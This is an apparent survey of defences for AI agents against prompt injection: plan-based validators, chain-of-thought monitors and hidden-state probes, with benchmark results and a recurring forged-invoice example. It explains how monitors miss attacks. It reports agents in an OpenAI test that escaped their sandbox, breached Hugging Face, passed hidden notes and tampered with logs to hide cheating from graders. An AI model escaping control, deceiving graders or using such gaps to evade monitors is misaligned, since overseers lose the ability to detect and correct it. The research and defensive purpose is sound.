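*DRIFT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence in which a language model, the Secure Planner, writes a plan before the agent calls any tool. The planner reads the user's request, breaks it into subtasks, and writes the shortest sequence of tool calls that would complete them. For each call, it adds a checklist of the required arguments and where their values should come from. Planted instructions cannot affect this plan because the planner writes it before the agent opens any documents.

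The checklist is needed because an attack can use the same tools as the task. In an example from Li and colleagues, a user asks for a flight from Paris to London. An injected instruction to book a flight from London to New York uses the same booking function, so a check of function names alone would miss it. The checklist specifies both cities, so the altered call fails the check.

Once the agent starts work, a Dynamic Validator compares each proposed call with the planned sequence and its arguments with the checklist. If both match, the call goes ahead. Unplanned calls are also common in legitimate work, so the validator's response depends on what the call can do. A call that only reads data, such as fetching the inbox, goes ahead. If a call would change data or affect a third party, a language model judges whether it serves the user's original request. If it does, the call goes ahead and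 the system adds it to the plan. Otherwise, the system asks the user.

The last component, the Injection Isolator, reads each tool result and removes any instructions that conflict with the user's request before the result enters the agent's memory. It covers attacks that involve no unusual tool call, such as a planted instruction to recommend a particular hotel in the final answer.

For the accounts agent, the plan might be to list the month's invoices, open each one and pay each supplier the amount due. That plan doesn't include the change to Northfield's record at turn 3, so the validator has to decide whether updating a supplier's bank details serves a request to pay invoices. If it rejects the update, the firm gets a question six turns before the payment. But suppliers do change banks, so a model could easily approve the update. The payment at turn 9 then matches the plan, with the right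 supplier and the right amount. The isolator has the same difficulty, because a note about a new bank account doesn't obviously conflict with paying the bill.

### DRIFT's benchmark results

Li and colleagues added the components one at a time to a GPT-4o-mini agent and tested each version on AgentDojo, the benchmark Kolluri and colleagues also used.

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
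|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.55% | 48.27% | 30.67% |
| Planner | 43.22% | 36.17% | 2.14% |
| Planner and validator | 58.48% | 45.82% | 5.41% |
| Planner, validator and isolator | 57.29% | 50.93% | 1.35% |
| Isolator only | 61.49% | 50.09% | 8.96% |

The fixed plan alone stops most of the attacks, but the agent completes about a third fewer ordinary tasks. Task completion falls sharply once a task needs three or more calls, because the plan can't account for what the agent finds along the way. Letting the validator approve deviations recovers most of the lost tasks but more than doubles the rate of successful attacks, presumably because some of the deviations it approves come from the attacker. The isolator then stops most of those attacks.

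The final 1.35% is an average over AgentDojo's four kinds of task. No attacks succeeded in the messaging and travel tasks, and 0.54% succeeded in the office tasks. The rate was 4.86% in the banking tasks, which are the closest to the accounts agent's work. The tests also assumed that the user would answer every question with a refusal. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands suggests that real users may be less careful, in which case DRIFT would let more attacks through.

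Li and colleagues also tried attacks written to get past the isolator, which they regard as the only component an attacker can target. Hand-written attacks raised the overall success rate to 2.05%, and an automated method that repeatedly rewrites an attack raised it to 1.97%. Unlike the Northfield note, neither kind of attack was designed to cause a deviation that looks like part of the job.

Li and colleagues tested defences on AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks, and all of them did badly. CaMeL, the information-flow system, completed no tasks. DRIFT best balanced security with completing tasks, but the researchers still see a large gap between current defences and practical use. Doing badly on open-ended tasks is a serious limit for a method based on early plans, because people often give agents a task when they don't know what steps it will take.

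DRIFT used 2.37 million tokens on the AgentDojo tasks, nearly three times as many as the undefended agent. A much simpler defence, which gives the agent only a few relevant tools, let 7.6% of attacks succeed and used fewer tokens than the undefended agent. So an ordinary restriction on permissions can provide part of the benefit of knowing the task in advance, without checking each step against a plan.

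### Judging the current plan

The plan-review layer in *AgentWard*, called decision alignment, compares each proposed action with the user's request, the agent's memory and the context that earlier layers have accepted. It also reviews the logic that led to the action and checks sensitive arguments. It can then score the plan, rewrite it, require approval or block it.

The prototype runs on OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, and uses a language model as the judge. Warnings carry over from one turn to the next. In one case study, a user installs an add-on that contains disguised instructions. An early scan finds a mismatch between the add-on's description and its contents, but the mismatch is not enough to block the add-on. Later, the agent's programming task shifts towards reading a sensitive file and preparing to send it out. Using both the earlier warning and the new plan, the judge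 finds that the plan exceeds the task. The execution layer then tightens the agent's permissions and blocks the attempt to read the file.

A judge like this could use information that DRIFT's planner doesn't receive. If an input filter had marked Northfield's invoice as doubtful, the judge could hold the change of bank details. But the judge also reads anything harmful that the earlier layers accepted. *AgentWard* reports two case studies and no benchmark results, so its catch rate and false-alarm rate are unknown.

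*Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents* (Ying, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a theoretical design in which a monitor infers the agent's intention from its written reasoning and checks it against what the computer is actually doing. If the agent writes about summarising a file while it opens a network connection, the monitor intervenes. This would give little or no warning before the agent acts, because the monitor needs some behaviour to compare with the reasoning. It would also find no mismatch in the accounts agent, which writes that it will update Northfield's record and then does so.

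### Chain-of-thought monitoring

Many language models write out their reasoning step by step, in a chain of thought, before they answer or call a tool. A chain-of-thought monitor is usually another language model that reads this text for signs of misbehaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025) gives two reasons why this can work: the architecture of current models forces them to write down intermediate steps when a task is hard enough, and they have difficulty keeping information out of the text even when told to. In *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, OpenAI describes this difficulty as good news for safety.

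*Monitoring Monitorability*, a study by OpenAI, found that monitors that read the agent's reasoning outperform monitors that see only its actions. Longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. A developer could therefore replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons at length, which would be equally capable and easier to monitor but cost more overall. A weak monitor also did better when it spent more computation on each case, especially when it could read the agent's reasoning. Asking the agent follow-up questions and giving the monitor the reasoning behind its replies helped further.

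This comparison supports having monitors read an agent's reasoning while keeping checks on its actions. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, likewise recommends using chain-of-thought monitoring alongside existing safety measures, because it misses some misbehaviour.

The method suits an agent that knowingly does something it shouldn't, but someone has deceived the accounts agent. At turn 3 it would sincerely reason that the supplier has a new account and the record needs updating, so a monitor looking for bad intentions would find none. The monitor could raise an alarm only by detecting that the new account number came from an unverified note, a fact that a data label would already record.

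### The Hugging Face breach

One claim about lead time that is concrete enough to examine comes from an incident in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. The tests ran in an isolated environment with several safeguards turned off. Some of the 898 tasks may have been impossible, since 198 have never been solved by any model. Agents searched for the answers elsewhere. They left notes for each other on an internal server that supplied software packages, and by 8 July they had used a flaw in that server to reach the internet. On 11 July, they got a production server at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to disclose secret credentials. By 13 July, they had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI detected suspicious internal activity only on 19 July.

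In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is a counterfactual estimate, because OpenAI was not running the current system at the time. It had focused such monitoring on internal use of coding agents rather than on research tests.

The estimate is plausible because these agents often wrote openly about what they were doing, including when they tried to hide their cheating from automated graders by, for example, tampering with message logs. But OpenAI gives no false-alarm rate with the estimate, and a monitor that paged staff about every determined agent in a hacking test would have given the same warning. OpenAI also used its knowledge of the incident to improve its searches of past reasoning. If the current monitor benefited from that work,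 it would do better on this incident than on an unfamiliar one.

The early warning may not come from reading the reasoning, because the current monitor also examines tool calls and sequences of activity. OpenAI's preliminary tests of an action-level control were also encouraging. Its auto-review system, in which a second model checks tool calls that need elevated permissions, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. Auto-review was not running during the July tests either.

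How early an alarm must come to be useful also depends on which harm it has to precede. On 9 July, nearly two days before the first disclosure from Hugging Face, agents ran code in a workload belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud-computing company. An alarm "more than a day" before the Hugging Face breach could have come too late for that customer.

On 27 June, two weeks before the breach, a conventional security tool alerted OpenAI to scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to one of the hacking tests and found that the agents were using the package server as a message board, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. After a second alert on 5 July, OpenAI took the server offline. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a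 series of signals that the company missed or failed to act on. More warning might not have helped without a different response. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

### Reasoning written after the decision

Reasoning text can mislead a monitor even when the model isn't trying to hide anything. Several studies have found that it can omit the real cause of a decision. The model may also keep writing out its deliberation after it has, in effect, decided. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Reasoning Theater* by comparing the text with the model's hidden states.

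Researchers gave multiple-choice questions to two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS, and cut the reasoning off at successive points. At each point, they tried to predict the model's final answer by using a probe to read its hidden states, by making the model answer immediately, and by having a separate language model read the text so far and report which answer, if any, the reasoning had reached. Simple linear probes did little better than chance, because no single token reliably carries the answer. The successful probes learned which tokens to give weight to across the whole text.

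On MMLU-Redux, a set of questions that mostly need recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from near the start, long before the text reader could identify an answer. But on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods began near chance for DeepSeek-R1 and improved together, which suggests that the model was working the answer out as it wrote.

Boppana and colleagues measure the gap by comparing how fast the accuracy of the probe and the text reader changes during the reasoning. A value of 0 means that they improve at the same rate. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science questions. GPT-OSS scored 0.435 and 0.227, so its gap was smaller on the harder science questions but did not close.

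This suggests that an agent's written reasoning reveals more about a long break-in than about a simple payment. The agents that breached Hugging Face had to work through many unfamiliar technical problems. The accounts agent needs hardly any reasoning to copy an account number from an invoice, and its model may have selected the update before writing anything about it. This is an extrapolation, because the experiment used exam questions with no tools and no harmful actions. The text reader could also decline to name an answer, so some of the gap may come from cases where it declined but could have answered correctly.

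Reasoning written after the agent has settled on an action can still be useful to a monitor. An agent that has already decided to change the record may say so before it makes the call, so the monitor can still raise the alarm, though with less lead time. Some extended reasoning also reflects real changes in the model's answer. When DeepSeek-R1 or GPT-OSS backtracked or wrote of a sudden realisation, the probe almost always found a large shift in the predicted answer within the same response. If the accounts agent's reasoning abruptly changed course after it opened an invoice, there would be some reason to take that seriously.

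### How monitorability could decline

Chain-of-thought monitoring depends on properties of current models that developers could lose, sometimes without noticing. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses the broader term monitorability, which its *Technical primer* (2026) defines as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other available evidence. An agent with unreadable reasoning can therefore still be monitorable through its actions, provided the harmful ones look harmful.

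*Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 report from the institute by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, draws on interviews with 25 experts. It concludes that current oversight is likely to erode unless developers intervene, and identifies more than twenty ways this could happen. It rates chain of thought as the most informative signal available to monitors today, but one under significant pressure.

Training may also make a model's written reasoning less useful to monitors. Korbak warns that the reasoning could drift away from readable English, and that training could change it directly or as a side effect. For example, if developers penalise a model for suspicious-looking reasoning, it may learn to write innocent-looking reasoning and behave as before. Yet developers can have good reasons to train on the reasoning. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026)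 discusses process supervision, in which developers give feedback on the intermediate steps as well as the final answer. This may make models safer while making their reasoning less useful to monitors, and the Forum accepts that future research might justify the trade-off.

A change of architecture could remove written reasoning altogether. With latent reasoning, a model does its intermediate work inside its internal state and writes down only the result. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* reports that experts disagree about whether such designs will become dominant. Agents' memory could also become unreadable. Agents now keep most of their notes as text, so an investigator could open the accounts agent's memory and find the attacker's account number. Future agents may store memories as vectors, or keep updating the model's weights between sessions, and an investigator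 would then have no notes to read.

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) describes AISI's tests of new models before release. The results indicate that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

If readable reasoning disappears, action-level controls will remain, but the experts AISI interviewed disagree about whether they would be enough. Taylor and colleagues consider monitoring actions alone the minimum level of oversight. It works when the action itself is incriminating, such as an attempt to read another company's passwords, but Northfield's payment looks like any other. Taylor and colleagues see methods that read a model's internal representations as a promising backstop. Developers have started to use simple probes in some products, but the more advanced methods, including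 those that might reveal unspoken plans, are not yet mature enough for broad use where safety depends on them.

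## Reading the model's hidden states before a tool call

A probe can examine the language model's hidden states before the agent calls a tool, even when the agent's written reasoning looks innocent, as the accounts agent's does. Several research teams have built probes that separate harmful runs from harmless ones, in some tests far better than guard models do. There is weaker evidence that probes work early in a run, on unfamiliar tasks or against an attacker.

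### Fitting a linear probe

A probe's designer has to choose which layer and which tokens to read. Designers usually read the last token, because the model processes text from left to right and only the last token's state can reflect everything before it. Some average the states of many tokens instead.

Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, follow the standard recipe to detect incorrect tool calls. They first standardise each number in the hidden state by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that no number dominates merely because its values are large. The score for example i is then sᵢ = σ(w · hᵢ + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ). Fitting the probe means finding the w and b that minimise

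L = −Σ [yᵢ ln sᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − sᵢ)] + λ‖w‖²,

where yᵢ is 1 for an incorrect call and 0 for a correct one. The sum penalises confident mistakes most. A score of 0.79 adds 0.24 to L if the call really is incorrect and 1.56 if it is correct. The last term keeps the weights small. Hidden states contain thousands of numbers and researchers often have only hundreds of examples, so a probe without this term could fit accidents of its training data. The language model itself doesn't change.

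Yeats and colleagues fitted a separate probe at every fifth layer of 18 models, using 750 tool-calling problems per model. For most of the models they analysed, the probes reached AUROCs above 0.80 at most layers, with the best results in the middle and later layers. Many probes also stayed above 0.75 on types of error absent from their training data, so they had learned something more general than one kind of error. But these probes detect incorrect calls, and a harmful call can be correct. Northfield's payment names the right tool, supplier and amount, so this kind of probe would probably not flag it.

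A simpler method, the mean-difference direction, requires no fitting. Researchers average the hidden states of the harmful examples (μ₊) and of the harmless ones (μ₋), subtract, and scale the result to length 1:

v = (μ₊ − μ₋) / ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖.

The score of a new state is v · h. If the harmful examples average (1.0, 0.2) and the harmless ones (0.4, 1.0), then v = (0.6, −0.8). A new state of (0.9, 0.3) scores 0.30, and one of (0.5, 0.9) scores −0.42. Logistic regression can do better when some of the numbers are noisy or duplicate one another, but it also overfits more easily.

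The choice of token also determines how early a probe can raise an alarm. Yeats and colleagues read the last token of the finished call, when an ordinary action-level check could also examine the call. A probe can run slightly earlier by reading the last token before the model starts its reply, but the call's arguments don't exist yet. For the accounts agent, this earlier reading happens after it opens the invoice and before it writes the update to Northfield's record.

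### Pairs that differ only in a tool's description

Jiao and Anderson (2026), in *Agent Safety from Within*, examined what hidden states reveal about whole trajectories. They distinguish harmful content, which is visible in a request or action, from unsafe tool use, which depends on the tool, the authorisation or the source of an instruction. In one example, a user asks an agent to reconcile an invoice and the agent pays it. The vendor and amount are correct, but the user authorised only a review.

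To isolate unsafe tool use, the experiment used 180 pairs of trajectories. The trajectories in each pair had the same messages and final action, and differed only in the called tool's schema, which is the description of the tool's parameters that the model receives. In one pair, the agent passes a user's password to a Twitter login tool. In the safe version, the parameters are named username and password, and the schema describes both. In the unsafe version, they are named u and p and have no descriptions, so nothing indicates which one should receive the password.

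Jiao and Anderson measured how often the unsafe member of a pair got the higher score; guessing would give 50%. The outputs of three guard models did no better than guessing. But a mean-difference direction in the same guards' hidden states, calculated without the test pairs, ranked up to 94% of pairs correctly. In general-purpose models, the figure reached 98%. The signal was strongest in intermediate layers and declined towards the final layer, which produces a guard model's written label.

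A direction like this might detect only that some tool in the list has a poor description. As a control, the researchers made the same edit to a tool the agent never called, matched for schema length and list position. In Qwen3-4B, the direction ranked 98.1% of the original pairs correctly, but when the edited schema belonged to the unused tool, it ranked the edited version above the untouched one only 54.4% of the time. The direction therefore depends on the link between the edit and the agent's action.

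The comparison with guard outputs is somewhat unfair, because the direction came from labelled examples of exactly this contrast and the guards had no such examples. The result shows that the information is present in the hidden states, but not that the model represents it as a sign of danger. Every pair involves missing documentation, so the pairs don't test other problems, such as a forged account number on a genuine supplier's invoice. Nobody reran the agents to see whether anything went wrong.

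The researchers built another 258 pairs for harmful content. In one pair, a user asks how to modify a drone for aggressive use, and the agent refuses in one version and explains how in the other. The guard models' outputs ranked more than 70% of these pairs correctly, which fits the models' training as content moderators.

The directions for the two kinds of harm were nearly perpendicular in most layers, with a cosine similarity close to 0 (vectors that point the same way have a similarity of 1). Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular, so this could have been noise. But when Jiao and Anderson estimated the same direction twice, from separate halves of the pairs, the similarity reached 0.81 in Qwen and 0.87 in Llama. Developers therefore shouldn't expect a probe trained on harmful requests to detect misuse of a payment tool.

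### TACIT on familiar and unfamiliar benchmarks

Jiao and Anderson's monitor, TACIT, passes a whole trajectory through an unmodified language model and applies one logistic probe to the hidden states at a chosen layer, which is layer 22 of 36 for Qwen3-4B. A refined version, the multi-layer readout, selects the most informative hidden-state values from many layers and combines several classifiers.

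The tests used six benchmarks with 9,487 trajectories in total and measured macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the safe and unsafe classes. The F1 score for a class combines the share of the monitor's labels for that class that are correct with the share of the class's cases that the monitor finds. In the first test, the training data included part of every benchmark. In the second, TACIT scored each benchmark after training only on the other five.

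| Monitor | Benchmark partly in training | Benchmark held out of training |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDoG-4B, the best guard model | 62.3 | 61.1 |
| TACIT probe, Qwen3-4B | 80.7 | 62.6 |
| TACIT multi-layer readout, Qwen3-4B | 86.2 | 65.7 |
| TACIT probe, Llama-3.1-8B | 81.6 | 58.3 |
| TACIT multi-layer readout, Llama-3.1-8B | 85.4 | 63.5 |

TACIT's scores fall by about 20 points on unfamiliar benchmarks, where its simple probe on Llama scores lower than AgentDoG. AgentDoG received no new training in either test, and its score changes only because the second test covers more trajectories.

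Most of TACIT's lead in the first test therefore seems to come from training on similar data. Another experiment in the paper supports this. When the researchers fine-tuned all of Qwen3-4B on the same data and used its written verdicts, it scored 84.2, between the simple probe and the refined readout. The probe's clearer advantage is efficiency. It has 5,121 trained parameters, about a millionth as many as full fine-tuning trains, and TACIT scores a trajectory in 40 milliseconds without generating any text.

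AgentDojo, the benchmark closest to the invoice case, labels a trajectory unsafe only if the agent carries out a planted instruction. The refined readout on Qwen scored 76.9 when the training data included AgentDojo trajectories and 56.2 when it didn't. On Llama, all three versions of TACIT scored about 45 or 46 without AgentDojo training data, close to the score of about 45 that a monitor would get by labelling every AgentDojo run safe.

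TACIT can monitor an agent without access to the agent's own model. One benchmark contains runs by GPT-4o and other agents, and TACIT reads the hidden states of a second model, Qwen or Llama, as it processes the record of those runs. A firm could therefore use TACIT with a hosted agent whose hidden states are unavailable. However, the second model has only the record, so its hidden states can't reveal an aim that the agent never expresses in words or actions.

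The benchmark scores are also for completed trajectories, so they show that the probe can detect risk but not whether it can do so early. The same probe can score a partial trajectory, and Jiao and Anderson tried this on two unsafe runs. In one, an agent retrieves a note containing an instruction to email the user's search history to an outside address. The score was 0.31 at the user's request and rose to 0.98 after the agent searched the notes, before it sent the email. In the other, an agent changes the settings of a patient's neural implant without authorisation. The score was already 0.81 when the patient asked for help, before the agent had done anything.

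The second result could have been a false alarm, because a cautious agent given the same request might have refused to change the settings. Two runs are too few to estimate how often that happens. Jiao and Anderson leave calibrating scores for prefixes to future work, along with tests in which an alarm interrupts an agent.

### Predicting whether a tool call is needed and how risky it is

Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, do read the agent's own model before each action. The researchers, who work at the bank Barclays, average the hidden states of the last 32 tokens before the agent responds. They then pass the average at each chosen layer through a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a long list of features, most of them zero:

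z = φ(W · h + b).

Here W and b are the autoencoder's weights and constants, and φ is a function that sets most features to zero. A feature often responds to one recognisable kind of text, such as passwords or numerical data, so a person can inspect what contributed to an alarm. Two linear probes read these features. The Tool-Need probe predicts whether the next step requires a tool, and the Tool-Risk probe predicts whether the next tool action is low, medium or high risk.

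Tatsat and Shater trained both probes on NVIDIA's Nemotron function-calling dataset and tested them on steps that they had set aside.

| | GPT-OSS 20B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Tool-Need accuracy | 75.3% | 71.4% |
| Tool-Risk accuracy | 90.3% | 88.5% |
| Accuracy of always answering "low risk" | 88.8% | 86.7% |
| High-risk actions labelled high risk | 49 of 69 | 61 of 89 |

Nearly all the tool actions are low risk, so the Tool-Risk probe can have high overall accuracy even if it misses many high-risk actions. On GPT-OSS, it catches 71% of the high-risk actions, with a false-alarm rate of about 2%.

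Still, the risk labels come from keywords in tool names. Searches count as low risk, writing a file as medium, and sending an email or running a shell command as high. Once the agent has written its call, ordinary code can look up the tool's name and assign the same label without error. The probe's advantage is that it can predict the label slightly earlier. The probe wouldn't help much with Northfield's payment, because a payment tool would get the same label whether the account number was genuine or forged.

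The proposed monitor would use the two scores to decide whether to allow an action, send it for review, run it in a sandbox or block it. It could also pause an agent that is about to answer without a tool it appears to need. When Tatsat and Shater replayed Nemotron tasks, GPT-OSS failed to call a tool on 34.2% of the steps that required one, and the Tool-Need probe flagged about three quarters of these omissions. The researchers didn't test whether acting on the scores makes an agent safer.

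Using sparse features to make the alarms inspectable also reduces accuracy. Probes on the original hidden states did better, predicting risk correctly 94.0% of the time for GPT-OSS and 96.3% for Gemma. The sparse features aren't always informative. Gemma's strongest risk features concern passwords and logins, which makes sense, but GPT-OSS's include one for "motivation / overcoming challenges".

Without retraining, the sparse Tool-Risk probe agreed with the assigned risk level less than half the time for both models on a different benchmark. In one stock-trading task, it labelled all five steps high risk, including two that only looked up information. The Tool-Need probe transferred better, with 87.7% agreement for GPT-OSS and 77.7% for Gemma.

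### Agent MechSuits and harm one step ahead

*Agent MechSuits* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) predicts harmful actions directly instead of using tool names as a stand-in. It studies agents that use Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B to operate a computer through typed commands, on 98 malicious and 96 harmless tasks. Before each action, a probe reads the hidden state of the last token in the agent's context.

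In the data for this probe, steps that directly carry out an attack count as harmful, while refusals and all steps of harmless tasks count as harmless. The data excludes the other steps of malicious tasks, including ambiguous preparation. On new tasks, the probe correctly classified 99.2% of steps with Llama, 97.5% with Qwen and 95.4% with Gemma. These figures would probably be lower if the ambiguous steps were included.

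Luo and colleagues applied the same probe one turn before a harmful step to test whether it could give earlier warning. It raised an alarm in 12 of 13 cases for Llama and 30 of 31 for Qwen. Gemma had no such cases, as it tended to attempt the whole attack in its first command.

The paper's reported accuracies of 92.31% and 96.77% are catch rates, because every case comes just before a harmful step. A monitor that always raised an alarm would score 100%, and there are no harmless steps from which to calculate a false-alarm rate. The user's request was malicious in these tasks, so the probe may have responded to the request rather than to an approaching harmful command. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which read only the text, caught 11 of the 13 cases and 26 of the 31. Luo and colleagues call the result preliminary.

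An alarm triggers steering, a change to the hidden states meant to alter the agent's next action. The system finds the ten numbers in the hidden state that best distinguish harmful from harmless steps, then adds an amount α to each at every token. This lowered the rate of harmful actions from 73.8% to 16.7% for Llama, from 91.3% to 4.4% for Qwen and from 92.9% to 14.3% for Gemma. It also caused repetitive or truncated output in 28.3%, 13.0% and 14.3% of cases, respectively. Steering ten randomly chosen numbers lowered the harmful rate to about 26% for both Llama and Qwen, so part of the benefit comes simply from disturbing the model.

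The probe triggers the intervention, but the system also depends on judging actions to choose what the agent does next. After each alarm, a language model tries several values of α, usually about eight, and rates the safety and usefulness of the action each one produces. The agent then takes the best-rated action. With the whole system running, agents still completed 91% to 96% of the harmless tasks they could complete without it.

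Luo and colleagues also tested indirect prompt injection, which the probe did not reliably detect. When the researchers triggered the steering themselves at the right step, the attack success rate fell from 86.7% to 6.7%. The accounts agent faces this kind of attack, and nothing would trigger the steering if the probe didn't raise an alarm.

### Probes under attack

Prompt injection can also weaken probes that predict ordinary mistakes. In *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, Bhandari and Lingthep (2026) trained probes on AgentDojo runs without attacks and tested them on three kinds of attack. Each probe read the hidden state at the last token before the agent wrote its call. As a comparison that needs no training, they also measured the entropy of the finished call, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible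 tokens.

Entropy had a higher AUROC than the probe in all twelve combinations of model and condition. The largest gap was for Qwen2.5-14B in the system override condition, where the probe scored 0.431 and entropy 0.758. An AUROC below 0.5 means the probe gave correct calls higher scores than incorrect ones more often than the reverse. Most of the other gaps were small enough to be due to chance. Bhandari and Lingthep also read only the final layer, which Yeats and colleagues found may not be the best choice. A practical disadvantage of entropy is that it isn't available until the model has written the call.

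Yeats and colleagues found the opposite in tests without attacks, where their probes outperformed perplexity, a similar measure of the model's uncertainty. A probe that works well on ordinary tasks may therefore lose its advantage when an attacker is involved.

A perfect score on the contrasting examples used to build a direction can also be misleading. *Exposure Is Not Commitment* (2026) cites work by Fomin and colleagues in which a direction had an AUROC of 1.000 on those examples but did not fire in any of 143 audited cases where the model went on to act unsafely. The direction may have detected the situation rather than the coming action.

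### Explaining alarms with GAVEL

A reviewer can't tell from a single risk score what set off an alarm. *GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by detecting small concepts separately and combining them with written rules. Its 23 concepts, called "cognitive elements", include creating content, threatening someone, building trust and discussing payment tools.

To collect examples of an element, they ask the model to think about it while revising a relevant sentence, and record the outputs of the model's attention mechanism, which combines information from different tokens. A small neural network then learns to recognise each element. As the model generates text, this network estimates which elements are present at each token, and a rule fires when the required combination has appeared. The phishing rule is

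create content AND (tell the user to click OR tell the user to provide something OR personal information).

When the rule fires, a reviewer can see which elements were present and which words triggered them. The owner can also change the rule without retraining the detector, as long as the elements the new rule uses already exist.

GAVEL can also produce a continuous score. If a rule requires elements with probabilities p₁ to pₖ, the score is their geometric mean, (p₁ · p₂ · … · pₖ)^(1/k). For probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the score is about 0.43, while the ordinary average is 0.63. The geometric mean suits a rule that requires every element, because one missing element lowers the score substantially.

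Rozenfeld and colleagues tested GAVEL's rules on nine kinds of misuse in synthetic conversations, with Mistral-7B as the model. The average AUROC was 0.99, and false-alarm rates were at most 2% on harmless conversations about similar subjects. A classifier trained on whole misuse categories averaged 7% false alarms. But GAVEL's false-alarm rate was 8.8% on one collection of ordinary chats, which would produce many false alarms in a busy service. GPT-4.1 wrote both the training examples and the nine test sets, so real conversations may be harder to classify. GAVEL added less than 1% to the model's running time.

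The tests didn't include agents that call tools. The accounts firm could write a rule such as "change payment details AND use information from an outside document", after building detectors for both elements. If the rule raised an alarm at turn 3, a reviewer would know to check the bank details and the invoice they came from. That would be more useful than a risk score of 0.79, but an honest change of bank would trigger the same rule. The firm would also have to choose how many earlier turns the rule covers. GAVEL usually counts an element as present if it has appeared anywhere in the conversation, so in a long task, a bank change and an unrelated document many turns apart could together trigger an alarm.

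## Turning hidden states into words

A probe detects only what it was trained to detect. If a firm trains one probe to detect harmful requests and another to detect forged bank details, neither will help when the accounts agent starts approving refunds to itself. Researchers at Anthropic have published two methods that put a hidden state into words without anyone first choosing what to look for. The Jacobian lens returns a list of single words, and a natural language autoencoder writes a short description. Both require white-box access. A third option is to ask the model what is going on inside it, which anyone can do.

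### The Jacobian lens

If a hidden state changed slightly, which words would the model become more likely to write, either now or later? Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, answer this with derivatives. Let hₗ(t) be the hidden state at layer l and token t, and let h_final(t′) be the final layer's hidden state at the same token or a later one. The Jacobian is a matrix that records how far each number in the final state moves when each number in the earlier state changes a little. The researchers calculate it on 1,000 passages of ordinary text, then average over the passages and over all pairs of tokens with t′ ≥ t:

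Jₗ = E[∂h_final(t′) / ∂hₗ(t)].

The averaging removes effects specific to one passage. Suppose a small change to the hidden state raises the score of "fraud" by 0.9, 1.1 and 1.0 in three passages, and changes the score of "Tuesday" by 3, −2 and −1. The averages are 1 and 0, so the lens links the change to "fraud" but not to "Tuesday".

To read a new hidden state, the lens multiplies it by Jₗ, which stands in for all the remaining layers, and then applies the model's own last step:

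lens(hₗ) = softmax(W · norm(Jₗhₗ)).

Here norm rescales the vector, W is the matrix the model uses to score every token in its vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into proportions that add up to 1. The highest-scoring tokens are the words this hidden state tends to make the model output, averaged over many contexts.

An older method, the logit lens, leaves out Jₗ and treats every layer as if it used the final layer's coordinates. *J-Space* (2026), an independent explainer, compared it with the Jacobian lens on Google's small open model Gemma 3 4B, using a prompt about the animal that spins webs. The Jacobian lens ranked "spiders" first at layers 22 to 24 of 34, while "spider" appeared in the logit lens only after layer 26.

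Every token in the vocabulary has its own direction at each layer. This gives more directions than the hidden state has numbers, so combining enough of them could produce any hidden state. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of states that can be built by adding positive amounts of only a few directions, usually no more than 25. The J-space part of a hidden state is the nearest point in that set. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, it accounts for no more than about 10% of the variation in hidden states. The word lists are mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and in the last few layers they show little except the next token.

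### Swapping one unspoken word for another

A readable list doesn't prove that the model uses the words in it. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a sentence to complete about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spider" appeared in the middle layers, though neither the prompt nor the answer contained it. When the researchers swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the hidden states and changed nothing else, the answer changed from 8 to 6.

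Across 50 questions with an unspoken middle step, swaps like this produced the answer matching the new word 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. A second experiment, with 90 questions, represented each middle step without using the lens, then split that representation into its J-space part, typically 10–15% of the variance, and the remainder.

| What the researchers swapped | Answers that followed the swap |
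|---|---|
| Directions from the lens | 60% |
| J-space part of the separate representation | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 6% |

This kind of reasoning therefore depends mostly on the small J-space part, while other tasks hardly depend on it. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space as the model processed a Spanish passage, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in the passage's language, but it continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Removing the most active J-space directions across a wide band of layers reduced accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero but left multiple-choice scores nearly unchanged.

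### Intentions and suspicions in the J-space

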